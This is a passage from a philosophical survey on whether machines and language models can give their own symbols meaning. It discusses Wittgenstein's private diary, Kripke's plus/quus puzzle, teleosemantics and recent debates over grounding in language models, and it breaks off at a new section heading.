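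He applied the same account to people, using the example of Edwin Meese, who worked for President Reagan. On this account, when Meese thinks about Reagan, he is manipulating symbols that refer to Reagan under the standard sound interpretation. He manipulates different symbols to think about the name "Reagan". The idea that the name refers to the man is a third symbol structure, used mainly by the parts of the mind that handle language. If this is right, a self-attribution is one more expression in the system. It can be true or false, just as CAR-COMING can, but it doesn't create the connection it describes.

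People feel that they have something better than this. McDermott imagines a castaway who comes home after twenty years and hears everyone blame their troubles on somebody called Reagan. At first he knows only the name, but after learning a few more facts and seeing Reagan on television, he feels that he knows who Reagan is and can think about him directly. McDermott considers this feeling an illusion, because the castaway has only collected information bit by bit, with no definite point at which he became acquainted with the man. If so, a person's sense of being in touch with what a word means is weak evidence about how the word gets its meaning, and a machine's claim to the same sense would be no better evidence. McDermott asks how machines might come to think about their own meanings as people do, but leaves the question open.

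### Sloman's conditions

Two years after the panel, Sloman published a fuller answer. He imagined a user (a person, animal or machine) with a language for referring to things in some world. He listed about a dozen typical conditions for using symbols with understanding, without trying to define understanding, and asked how a machine might meet each one. The table gives a selection.

| Condition | How a machine might meet it |
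|---|---|
| It associates symbols with things in a world. | An address directs its activity to a location in memory. |
| Some of the things are abstract. | It uses certain symbols to count and add. |
| The meaning of a complex symbol depends on its parts. | The value of an arithmetical expression depends on the numbers and signs in it. |
| It can treat its symbols as objects. | It can compare two patterns or add one to an address. |
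| It can tell true statements from false ones. | It examines a location and acts only if the contents are as stated. |
| It can extend its language. | It adopts new rules or axioms for a new symbol. |
| It uses symbols to form goals and plans. | Planning programs do this in simple cases. |

Sloman thought that different selections from his list of conditions give different concepts of understanding, and that it is pointless to ask which is right. Ordinary computers already meet several of the conditions, and a machine meant to be useful only as a slavish servant might not need to meet many more. But he thought that human understanding also requires that information matter to the one who has it, so a machine with that kind of understanding would need its own desires and preferences.

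His list improves on asking the machine what its symbols mean, because most of the conditions concern what it does with them. Some of the conditions still allow rival interpretations. The binary adder that gives x + y under one labelling and x + y + 1 under another handles its symbols in a way characteristic of arithmetic, but we can't tell from this which numbers the symbols stand for.

Sloman noticed a similar problem with the manual that assigns "true" to 1 and "false" to 0. In formal logic, one can swap "true" with "false" and "and" with "or", and every rule still holds. This is the ambiguity of the AND gate on a larger scale, and the manual cannot remove it by stipulation. Sloman therefore looked for something that a machine does with truths but not with falsehoods. One suggestion was a convention by which the machine stores only the statements it accepts, so that a statement's presence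 in the store marks it as true. But a store of rejected statements could look the same. The convention distinguishes the two only if the machine also relies on the stored statements when it acts. Sloman thought the deeper difference lay in planning, since true beliefs generally help a machine achieve its goals, and in the machine's ability to find and correct its own errors.

The condition about extending a language comes closest to letting a machine stipulate meanings. Sloman pointed out that new concepts need not be translatable into old ones. Einstein's concept of mass, for example, cannot be defined in Newton's terms. A machine could introduce a new symbol by adopting axioms that partly define it. Sloman thought Woods meant the same thing by "abstract procedures".

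Axioms narrow down what a symbol can mean, but they may leave several possibilities. Suppose a machine adopts two axioms for its new symbols "point" and "line": any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two lines meet in exactly one point. The evening rota of three doctors in a surgery could satisfy both. Khan and Lee work together on Monday evening, Lee and Moss on Tuesday, and Khan and Moss on Wednesday. If the doctors are points and the evenings are lines, any two doctors share exactly one evening, and any two evenings have exactly one doctor in common. The axioms also hold if the evenings are points and the doctors are lines. More axioms would exclude the surgery, but Sloman accepted that axioms in general need not single out one meaning.

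Sloman was more optimistic about what Woods called a "completely accessible" world, which for a computer includes its memory locations, the patterns stored in them and the numbers it counts with. A machine can examine these directly, whereas it has only partial evidence about an external object such as the Tower of London. But Sloman warned that complicated systems also have limited access to their own workings, so even the words they use for their own states will be partly indeterminate in meaning.

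### Meaning as a relation between internal markers

In *What Did You Mean by That?*, Rapaport (2002) argues that a system can do everything meaning requires using only its own tokens. He calls his theory syntactic semantics because he thinks the relation between symbols and what they stand for can become a relation among the symbols.

Suppose a robot has a set of internal markers for words, including one for "horse", and another set that its camera produces, including one that appears when a horse is in view. The mapping from word markers to camera markers is a semantic relation between two sets. Rapaport proposes combining the sets, so that the link between "horse" and the camera marker becomes a relation between two members of a single set. Since the robot can follow such links by manipulating markers, it can do semantics by syntax alone. Rapaport thinks brains do the same, because a person's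 concepts and perceptions are both patterns of firing neurons.

The camera markers might themselves need interpreting, and so might whatever interprets them. Rapaport uses Smith's term "correspondence continuum" for such a chain, in which each domain explains the one before. He says that to stop the chain, the system must understand some domain in terms of itself, by being used to manipulating its markers. He compares this "syntactic understanding" to that of a pupil who solves equations by following rules for moving letters and numbers around, without thinking of an equation as a balance with equal weights on each side.

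A system of this kind makes its own attributions, and engineers could find them by tracing the links. It is less clear why linking two markers would give either of them a meaning. The entries in Harnad's Chinese dictionary are also linked to one another, but the learner cannot tell from the links which entries refer to horses. The camera marker seems more promising because horses cause it, and Rapaport agrees that outside things cause some internal markers. But he also holds that understanding or modelling cognition does not require an outsider's view of how markers correspond to the world. If the marker is about horses because horses cause it, an investigator would want to check that correspondence.

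Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, defended the Chinese room against Rapaport's earlier Korean Room argument, in which a Korean scholar who knows no English becomes an authority on Shakespeare by reading him in translation. Jahren built a new thought experiment like Searle's, designed to meet Rapaport's own specifications for an AI system, and concluded that Searle's argument survives. He accused Rapaport of assuming what he had to prove, because he thought Rapaport's arguments convince only someone who already accepts strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

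The objection also applies where Rapaport stops the chain. The man in Searle's room is completely familiar with manipulating symbols, so Searle would not accept "syntactic understanding" as understanding. The example of the pupil doesn't settle the matter, because she can already count apples and knows what it means for a number to be unknown. Rapaport can reply that Searle also makes an assumption when he takes it as obvious that the man lacks something that matters.

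Rapaport says that an expression's meaning for a system is its location in the system's whole network of expressions. No two networks are exactly alike, so no two people mean exactly the same thing by their words. He accepts this and explains communication as negotiation. A listener who misunderstands a speaker has to ask her what she meant, in a language they share, rather than reprogram her. They can stop when the remaining misunderstandings are too small to matter. This is a sensible description of conversation, but it would be a weak test of what a machine means, because two speakers could agree on every sentence they exchanged while a third person who interpreted both speakers' words differently found the conversation equally coherent.

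### A stipulation is made of tokens

A glossary entry is made of tokens that also need interpretation. Suppose the computer with the ambiguous logic gates stores the string "High voltage stands for TRUE". This string supports the usual reading only if "TRUE" is read in the usual way. Since "TRUE" is a token in the same computer, someone who adopts the opposite convention will reinterpret it as well.

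| | High voltage | The token "TRUE" | Is the declaration correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reading | truth | truth | yes |
| Swapped reading | falsity | falsity | yes |

The declaration is correct on both readings, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. The machine could add that by "TRUE" it means what is really the case, but "really" and "the case" are tokens too. Putnam made the same objection to philosophers who hoped to fix what a language refers to by adding a theory of reference to it, arguing that the added theory was just more theory, which needed interpreting like the rest.

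The machine only produced the string "TRUE". That word already has a meaning in English, but a reader who relies on that meaning has brought in an outside interpretation.

The usual way to stop the regress is to point to something the system does. When a memory address sends a signal to one location, the machine has no further instruction to interpret. Sloman and Rapaport both stop the regress at a point like this, although they describe it differently. Their answer shows that a machine can use its tokens without first consulting a definition of them. It is less helpful for settling a dispute between two readings by appeal to the system's words, because on this answer the words add nothing to the behaviour, which may fit both readings.

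### The diary

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) argues against a different kind of stipulation, in which someone gives a sign a meaning that nobody else could learn. In section 258, a man wants to keep a diary about a certain sensation, and he writes "S" on every day that he has it. He can't define the sign in words, so he tries to fix its meaning for future use by concentrating on the sensation, as if pointing to it inwardly. But when he writes "S" next week, he has nothing to check his judgement against. Whatever seems right to him will be right, and Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to speak of "right" here.

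Consulting his memory would not help, because his memory of the sensation is what he needs to check. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

A simple program can have the same problem. Suppose it labels an internal value of 0.80 "S", stores that value as a sample, and applies the label again whenever a later value is within 0.10 of the sample. Each time it applies the label, it replaces the sample with the new value. If the value falls by 0.05 at every step, the program will still label it "S" at 0.30 without having broken its own rule. A program that kept the original sample would have stopped applying the label at 0.65. In the first program, a later value can be labeled "S" however far it is from 0.80.

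An engineer can print out the two programs' values and compare them, so their signs, unlike the diarist's, are not private in Wittgenstein's sense. His argument therefore does not exclude every attribution that a machine makes without help. It applies to a machine's claim that one of its tokens means something only the machine could ever recognise, when no record of its states or behaviour could show the claim to be wrong.

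Some philosophers have rejected the argument even for sensations. A. J. Ayer argued that every check has to end with somebody recognising something. A traveller who is unsure of a train time can look at the timetable, but then he has to trust his eyes. If nobody may rely on recognition without a further test, no test can be completed, and the diarist is no worse off than anyone else. Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that the argument depends on the principle that a claim has no meaning unless someone can verify it. Perhaps the diarist does use "S" for the same sensation every time but cannot prove it.

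This complaint depends on the difference between a meaning that exists independently and independent evidence of that meaning. Wittgenstein's argument does not clearly rule out that the diarist's sign has a meaning nobody can check. But it shows that the diarist's certainty adds no evidence, since he would be just as certain if his use of the sign had drifted.

Wittgenstein also describes how the diary could become useful. Suppose the man discovers that whenever he writes "S", an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can then report a rise without using the instrument, and others can check how often he is right. It no longer matters whether he has correctly recognised an inner sensation, as long as the readings agree with his reports. A machine could acquire a sign in the same way, by finding that one of its states occurs whenever a thermometer shows that its processor is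 overheating. But the thermometer would then be the standard for using the sign, whatever the machine had originally declared.

### Plus and quus

Even a public sign, used consistently for years, may not have a settled meaning. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) draws this problem from Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she ought to have said 5, because in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, "quus":

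x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has done so far fits both plus and quus: 20 + 30 is 50, and so is 20 quus 30. She may say that she always meant to count the two groups together. The sceptic will answer that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the usual result for small groups and 5 when either group has 57 or more members. Her explanation only adds more words that fit both readings, so the regress returns. Kripke's sceptic grants complete knowledge of her behaviour and her mind, and asks which fact in either could make it true that she meant plus, not how anyone could find out what she meant.

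An engineer can open a computer and rule out quus as Kripke defined it, but not every function like it. A program for quus would need a step that compares each number with 57, and a program for plus has no such step. The engineer could also just enter 68 and 57 and check the answer. But the sceptic can move the cut-off to 100 million. A calculator that accepts at most eight digits can never receive a number that large, so the same circuits serve for plus and for the new function, and inspecting them cannot show which one the calculator computes.

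Kripke also asked what determines whether a machine has malfunctioned. Suppose a machine can only give results from 0 to 255 and starts again from 0 after 255. It gives 44 for 200 + 100, which is a mistake if it is supposed to add, but correct if it is supposed to add and drop multiples of 256. Engineers settle such questions by asking what the designer intended. The note "this routine adds" in the program is another expression of somebody's intention, and if the program wrote the note itself, we need to know why the note should take precedence over what the routine does.

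Some philosophers reply that what she meant depends on her dispositions, that is, on how she would answer if asked. Kripke objects that people are disposed to make mistakes, and that nobody is disposed to answer a sum too long to read in a lifetime. Supporters can appeal to how she would answer under ideal conditions, but they then have to describe those conditions without defining them as the ones in which she adds correctly.

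David Lewis thought that some functions are more natural candidates for being meant than others, regardless of what anyone thinks about them. Plus would then be a better candidate than quus, because quus has an arbitrary break in it. Researchers assume something similar when they prefer simple mappings. If Lewis was right, this would help a great deal in fixing what symbols mean, but it would not help with the AND gate, whose two readings are equally simple.

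Other readers, including John McDowell, argue that Kripke misunderstood Wittgenstein. They cite a passage in which Wittgenstein says that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in how they follow the rule in actual cases. They think the sceptic is wrong to assume that a sign has no meaning until something interprets it. This answer is attractive for the people McDowell has in mind, who are brought up in a practice of counting and correcting one another, but it is disputed whether anything in a machine amounts to grasping a rule in that sense.

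Kripke's own solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for a fact about the individual that determines what she means. People are entitled to say that she means plus as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough. If the same applied to a machine, its users would have the authority to say what it means. A machine running alone could not mean plus, because there would be nobody for it to agree with.

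### Treating a declaration as a hypothesis

These arguments count against the idea that a system's statement about its own tokens is true because the system made it. The statement can still be true, and an investigator can treat it as a hypothesis about the system's processing and test it like anyone else's.

Suppose a bridge program reports that cell 9 of its memory holds the number of clubs left in its opponent's hand. If the opponent starts with four clubs and plays one, the number should go from 4 to 3. If she then plays a spade, it should stay at 3. If an engineer changes the number to 0, the program should plan for an opponent who cannot follow suit in clubs. Somebody who had never heard of bridge could record the contents of the cell and the program's next card. The report is false if the number falls when the opponent plays spades, and it is seriously incomplete if changing the number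 makes no difference to the program's play.

The investigator has to read the report as English to know which tests to run. Someone who thought "clubs" meant spades would expect the cell's value to fall at the wrong moments, and the test would fail. A successful test therefore supports the report together with a way of reading it. It cannot distinguish between readings that always give the same number, such as "the clubs she has left" and "thirteen minus the clubs that are not in her hand".

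A program might be better placed than an engineer to form such hypotheses, since it can examine its memory while it plays. It would take experiments to find out whether language models have a similar advantage when they describe their own states. Even if they do, a model's report that a vector stands for Paris would need the same tests as a researcher's claim that it does.

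## Whether error, action and history can settle meaning without an interpreter

The adding machine that never carries gives 22 for 17 + 15. This answer is wrong if the machine's job is to add, and right if its job is to add each column separately. If only people can decide which job a machine has, they also decide when its tokens are false, and its meanings depend on them to that extent. Several philosophers have instead looked for the standard of correctness in the machine's own activity or in the history that produced it.

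### Errors a robot can detect

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, thinks that a state represents something for a system only if the system itself could find out that the state is wrong. In his theory, interactivism, representation begins when an internal state leads the system to anticipate a certain outcome of a certain action. If the system acts and that outcome doesn't occur, the state was false, and the system has evidence of the error.

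Suppose a cleaning robot works in the surgery at night. Its camera measures the brightness of whatever is ahead, and a state called D switches on when the brightness exceeds a threshold of 75. D drives the robot forward and starts a five-second timer. If current is flowing into the battery when the timer ends, the robot stays where it is. If not, it switches D off, backs away and raises the threshold by 10.

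| Ahead of the robot | Brightness | Threshold | D | Current after five seconds | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charging dock | 90 | 75 | on | yes | stays |
| sheet of paper | 80 | 75 | on | no | backs away, raises the threshold to 85 |
| the same sheet | 80 | 85 | off | not tested | drives past |
| charging dock | 90 | 85 | on | yes | stays |

The robot made a mistake about the paper and corrected it in an empty building. A technician who didn't know what the robot was for could log the threshold and see that it rises only when D comes on and no current follows.

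Bickhard treats the outcome as another internal state, here the reading on the robot's current meter. The robot responds to the reading without needing to know what it means, so it can notice that there is no current without already representing current. This avoids a regress in which that earlier representation would need explaining too. But the meter can also be wrong, and if it sticks at "on", the robot will stay beside a sheet of paper until its battery is flat and never detect the error.

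This also gives D rather thin content, something like "driving forward from here will turn the meter on". If a cleaner leaves a spare charger with a white front on the floor, the robot will dock with it and detect no error, although an observer who took D to mean "the dock is ahead" would call this a mistake. Bickhard expects richer content to come from webs of anticipations. A toy block offers a child many linked possibilities of looking, turning and stacking, which all remain when the child leaves the room and comes back. A robot with enough linked anticipations could tell its dock from the spare charger.

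It is harder to explain why the missing current counts as a failure and not just as a different event. Bickhard answers that living things exist only as long as they keep certain processes going. A bacterium that swims towards sugar stays alive by doing so, which gives it a stake in the outcome. The robot has no such stake, since it can sit undamaged with a flat battery until somebody plugs it in. The need for current arguably belongs to the people at the surgery, who want clean floors. If so, the robot detects the error without an interpreter, but people decided that missing current counts as an error.

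Language models meet Bickhard's requirement better in some settings than in others. During training, software compares the model's prediction with the next piece of text and adjusts the model. But this checks the prediction only against the text, which may be false, and the comparison stops when training ends. A model that writes and runs its own programs is more like the robot. It may predict that a program will work, receive an error message and rewrite the code. An investigator could replace some of the error messages with false reports of success and count how often the model still rewrites the program.

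### States with a history

A simpler idea is that a state means whatever causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) illustrates the standard difficulty, which comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, with a state that normally responds to dogs but also responds to a horse in poor light. On this theory the state means "dog or badly lit horse", so its response to the horse was correct, and by the same reasoning no state could ever be wrong.

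Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s, adds the idea of a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is its function. Similarly, a state has the function of tracking dogs if it tracked them in the past and the system kept it for that reason. A state triggered by a horse instead fails to perform that function. Dretske emphasized learning, in which a state comes to control a movement because of what the state indicates.

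A state can have the function of detecting something and still be wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that when a missed predator could be fatal, an animal is better off tolerating many false alarms. Suppose a hare bolts at twenty shadows and only one belongs to a hawk. The alarm still has the function of detecting hawks, because the one true alarm explains why hares with this reaction survived. Teleosemantics handles this case better than Cummins's account of representation as simulation, on which a state that was wrong nineteen times out of twenty would hardly represent hawks at all. It also handles the case better than McDermott's account, which required a robot's sensors to produce expressions that are usually true.

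It does less well with the frog, the standard example in this debate. A frog snaps at flies, but it will also snap at a small lead pellet flicked past it. Whether snapping at the pellet is a mistake depends on what the internal state that triggers the snap means.

| If the state means | A fly passes | A pellet passes | A poisonous fly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "small dark moving thing" | correct | correct | correct |
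| "fly" | correct | error | correct |
| "frog food" | correct | error | error |

Nearly everything that fed the frog's ancestors was a fly, was food, and was small, dark and moving. Selection favoured frogs that snapped at such things, but it can't have favoured one of these descriptions over the others when all three applied to the same insects. Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the state, such as the tongue and the stomach, and takes the state to mean food because they succeeded only when there was food. Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, looks at what the frog's visual system responds to and takes the state to mean a small, dark, moving thing. They could agree about every fact of frog biology and still disagree about whether the frog is wrong about the pellet.

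Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries of this kind are misguided once we treat a theory of content as part of scientific explanation. A biologist who wants to know how frogs feed themselves can mention food, and one who studies the optic nerve can mention small dark shapes. This is sensible for biologists, but it lets the explainer's interests determine the content, much as they do in Egan's account of cognitive content as a gloss. History still rules out many readings. Numbers played no causal role in feeding frogs, so a teleosemanticist can answer Cummins's argument that success never favours a reading about events over one about numbers with the same structure. But history leaves open which description of the things that did affect the frog is the right one.

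Bickhard objects instead that a frog has no access to its evolutionary history. If that history fixes what the frog's state means, the frog may notice that the pellet is unpleasant to swallow, but it can never discover that it was wrong about the pellet. The frog makes the error, but only an outsider with a theory of the frog's past can identify it.

### Content and target

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, asks what representation must be like for error to be possible. He thinks earlier theories failed because they confused a representation's content, which is what it is true of, with its target, which is what the system is using it to represent on a particular occasion. If someone uses an accurate map of Leeds to find their way around Cardiff, the map's content is Leeds and its target is Cardiff. The error lies in the mismatch between content and target rather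 than in the map.

His own example is a chess program near the end of a game. To evaluate a series of moves, the program must represent the board as it would be afterwards. Instead it builds an accurate representation of a different position, which is a stalemate, so it calculates that the moves lead to stalemate and rejects its own move in the series. If the position after the moves had determined the content of the representation, there could have been no mistake. If the content had determined the target, the program would have accurately represented a position that it had no reason to evaluate.

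A representation's target comes from a function. A chess program might have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, which other parts of the program read to find where the pieces are. Whatever the program stores there has the current position as its target, even if it represents that position inaccurately. Cummins calls a mechanism that gives representations their targets in this way an "intender", though he doesn't suppose that it consciously intends anything. A simple visual system could be one, if its function is to represent the sizes, shapes and distances of nearby objects.

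This improves on his earlier account, in which the choice of target depended on what somebody wanted to explain. It also helps in checking a system's reports about itself. The bridge program may report that cell 9 holds the number of clubs left in its opponent's hand, when an engineer finds a 4 there and the opponent has only three. The report may be wrong about what the cell is for, or the cell may hold the wrong number. To decide which, the engineer needs to know how the program uses the cell. If the program reads cell 9 whenever it plans for the opponent's clubs, the report may be right about what the cell is for, and the mistake is in the number.

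On Cummins's account, an interpreter may still be needed to determine a representation's content or its target. Cummins bases content on shared structure, and many different things can share a structure. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that structural correspondences alone are not enough to give a language model content about the world, though it takes seriously the possibility that research could confirm such content. The target depends on a function, and in a chess program the programmers supplied the function. Cummins remarks that we name variables after their targets.

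### Meanings that nobody supplied

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi tried to exclude this sort of help altogether. In 2005 they reviewed fifteen years of attempts to solve the symbol grounding problem and judged them by a "zero semantical commitment" condition. A solution must not assume that the system has any meanings built in, and nobody may supply them from outside. The system may use its own sensors, memory and computing power. They concluded that none of the proposals met the condition.

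If a horse detector of the kind Harnad wanted learns from pictures that a trainer has labelled, it relies on the trainer's understanding of "horse". The cleaning robot has no labels, but its designer decided that D should lead it to wait for current. Natural selection seems safer, because evolution has no understanding from which the meanings could come.

Taddeo and Floridi later proposed their own solution, in which an agent's first symbols get their meanings from the internal states that accompany its actions. If one state always accompanies a turn to the left, the agent can attach a symbol to that state without anyone telling it what the symbol means. The philosopher Vincent Müller replied that no solution, including theirs, can meet the condition. Somebody still has to build an agent that attaches symbols to these states and not to others, and it is hard to say how much design the condition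 allows before the designer counts as supplying the meaning.

The condition is useful for finding hidden assumptions, but it is too strict as a test of whether meanings belong to a system, because a meaning can come from other people without continuing to depend on them. Children learn the word "uranium" from adults who already know what it means, but nobody thinks a child's use of the word is meaningful only while an adult is interpreting it.

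### Grounding a language model's vectors

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on this distinction when they argue that some language models have meanings of their own. Their vector grounding problem asks whether a model's vectors can be about things outside language, whatever readers take them to mean. They set aside proposals that connect words only with other representations, such as images, because we would then have to ask how the images connect with the world. In the version that Coelho Mollo and Millière published in 2026, they set two conditions for a state to refer to something in the world:

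- The state stands in a suitable causal relation to the thing, so that it carries information about it.
- A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Language models are causally connected to most things only indirectly, through text written by people who have seen and handled those things. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but can still think about it because of what others have said or written.

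The condition about history is harder to meet, because a language model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and a prediction can be good even if the text is false. The argument therefore relies on the later stage of training, when developers adjust the model to fit human preferences. Suppose a model gives two answers to the question of whether amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, and a judge looking for accuracy prefers "yes" to "no". Training then makes "yes" more probable. If some state in the model carries information about which drugs are penicillins, and this helped produce the true answer, training will tend to preserve or strengthen that state. On this account, the state now has the function of tracking penicillins. If it later responds to an unrelated drug, it misrepresents that drug, whether or not anybody notices. The model can make many such mistakes without the state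 losing its content, because the content depends on the state's function rather than its accuracy.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough to settle meaning. A model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello developed internal states that tracked the positions of the pieces. When researchers altered those states, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Tracking the board is a more efficient way to predict legal moves than memorising games, so training favours it. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited areas, because ordinary text rarely follows such strict rules.

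The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly marginal procedure at the end of training should determine whether a model's symbols are about anything, when models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, since quite simple organisms have meaningful states. For the same reason, they don't think a body is necessary or sufficient for meaning. A language model that sends commands to a robot but never learns from what the robot does gains no new reference from the robot's movements. In their own summary of the paper, they contrast this with recent systems whose training connects images and instructions with the success of physical actions.

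A theory based on history has a strange consequence for the philosopher Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. The copy has no past, so on the standard versions of teleosemantics its states have no content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the parallel result for language models. If an untrained model's random parameters happened to match a trained model's exactly, its states would refer to nothing, although even brief further training could begin to give them functions.

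If asked what one of their vectors means, the two models will produce the same answers with the same probabilities. Yet the answer "this vector stands for Paris" could be true of the trained model and false of its double. Neither the parameters nor the models' accounts of themselves could show which was which, so someone would have to look at the training records. Such a coincidence will never happen in practice, and developers can keep much better records of training than anyone has of frogs' ancestry. But if history fixes content, a model has no special authority about the facts that give its states their meaning.

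Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that grounded models understand anything. Certain neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them. Content may be one requirement for understanding, but they think there are others. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), which responds to the first version of their paper, asks what such grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. It would be very useful for checking a model's account of its states, because a state could then be right or wrong about the world before anybody interpreted it.

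### The truth or the raters' opinion

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* uses teleosemantics to argue against this conclusion. It argues that the states of a model trained only to predict text represent which words occur together, and that further training shifts what they represent towards human beliefs rather than the world.

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers. They prefer the true answer in 970 cases and the false one in the other 30, where they share a popular misconception. A state that tracked the raters' beliefs would help the model give the preferred answer every time, while one that tracked the truth would lead it to give the other answer 30 times. If a state's function is what it was selected for, "what the raters believe" fits the history slightly better than "what is true". The same problem arises with the frog, whose state could be about small dark shapes rather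 than food. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the raters were trying to pick true answers and mostly succeeded, just as Millikan can say that the frog's ancestors were after food. An investigator could check how the model handles the 30 misconceptions, but if it repeats them, it might have a state for truth that works badly or a state for the raters' beliefs that works well.

Developers can reduce the role of opinion by training on tasks where something other than a person checks the answer, such as writing programs, which either run or crash. A person still chooses the tasks, but a rater's opinion doesn't decide each result.

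Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, keep the standard of error firmly with people. They compare two sets of propositions, which can be written as

P<sub>AI</sub>(h) ⊆ P<sub>human</sub>(h).

Here h is a person's situation, including what the person knows and wants to find out. P<sub>AI</sub>(h) contains the propositions the person reads in the model's output, and P<sub>human</sub>(h) contains those a well-informed person could get from reliable written sources. The model has hallucinated if the first set includes anything the second lacks. In one of their examples, a customer service chatbot correctly answers a question about the programming language Python, but the answer counts as a failure because the company's documents cover only its own services. A false statement, however, is not a hallucination if the reliable written sources support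 it.

This is a reasonable definition of reliability for a company that wants its chatbot to keep to its documents. It can't show that a model has no contents of its own, because it already leaves the user to turn outputs into propositions. Floridi and colleagues also argue more directly that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, not that Paris is the capital of France. On their view, any connection between the model's states and Paris depends on the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the connection came from people, but deny that it still depends on an interpreter.

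Other critics doubt that more causes and history could ever be enough. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that reference is the only kind of grounding that matters here, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that any internal model of the world leaves some things out, and that nothing in the system determines which omissions are correct. Teleosemantics is meant to determine this by counting an omission as a fault if it stops a state from performing the function that explains its survival. The disagreement is over whether training a system to satisfy people can give its states functions of their own.

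Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, pressed this point with a much simpler device, the kind of controller that keeps a machine at a set speed or temperature. Engineers tune it until it works, so its internal states also have their settings because those settings succeeded. If such a controller meets both conditions, even simple machines commonly have meaning of this kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that without much damage to their view, because they never offered such meaning as a sign of intelligence.

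### Whether a model's sentences mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and understands her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a better interpretation available. Pronouns raise the same difficulty. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could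 be wearing the glasses and either could own them, so there are four readings even if the pronouns refer only to these two women. They argue that if a model without intentions produces these sentences, nothing makes one of the four readings correct.

They think the point also holds for sentences that are less obviously ambiguous. Any string of letters could have had indefinitely many meanings, and conventions determine which it has in a given language. A speaker's intention then determines which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. Speakers can't make words mean whatever they like, because they also have to expect their listeners to understand them.

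One reply is that a sentence with four readings is still very different from a meaningless one, since all four are about two women and a pair of glasses. Another reply concerns machines that nobody thinks have intentions. If the surgery's computer automatically sends Mrs Jones the message "Your appointment is on Tuesday" when it is on Wednesday, she can fairly complain that the message was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the staff who set up the system had suitable general intentions. But the people who build and use language models have general intentions too, so by this answer a model's sentences would also have meaning, though a meaning that comes from people.

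Coelho Mollo and Millière reply more ambitiously that an output gets its meaning from the internal states that produce it, so users can misread it. Suppose a model writes, "A bat is stuck in the window," and an investigator finds one state active in texts about the animal and another active in texts about cricket. If the animal state is active here, and replacing it with the cricket state changes the next sentence from one about wings to one about a handle, something in the model distinguishes the two readings much as Sita's belief does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still deny that this is an intention. The dispute would then be about whether meaning requires an intention or only something that, like an intention, distinguishes the readings.

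To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models trained only on text have no information about what words refer to, and so can't intend to refer to it. They add that the way models are trained and process information gives them none of the attitudes that meaning requires. The argument from text applies less well to models that also learn from images or from a robot's actions, so for those models the case depends more on the claim about attitudes. Someone who shares Dennett's view of belief would reject that claim, and would credit a model with an intention whenever doing so reliably predicted its behaviour.

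The best-known reply to the argument from text is that a model can defer to other speakers. People can use the name "Aristotle" for a man they never met because their community uses it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that deference happens, but think it passes on someone's intention rather than replacing it. If Sita overhears a stranger mention a bat and repeats the remark without knowing which kind, her report means whatever the stranger meant. A language model has learned from a vast number of people who used "bat" in both ways, so it is unclear whose intention it would be passing on. This objection works well for ambiguous words, but less well for a name that nearly everyone uses for the same philosopher.

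Inferentialists may reply that a model's words can have meaning without reference or intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this as well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also doubts that inferentialism applies to these models. It argues that the inferential patterns the theory describes involve earlier, non-linguistic representations of the world, which language models lack, though it allows that models may develop states that systematically track things outside language.

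If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model that outputs "this vector stands for Paris" makes no claim, true or false, because its sentence has no meaning. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such outputs. An investigator could test whether the vector stands for Paris, but would then be testing their own claim rather than the model's.

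## Experiments in which machines make up their own symbols

A language model learns its words from people, so a sceptic can always say that people supplied the meanings. Some researchers have tried to rule this out by building machines that start without a vocabulary and have to invent one. No dictionary defines the invented words, so the researchers have to work out from what the machines do whether a word stands for anything, and if so, what.

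### How two machines agree on a word

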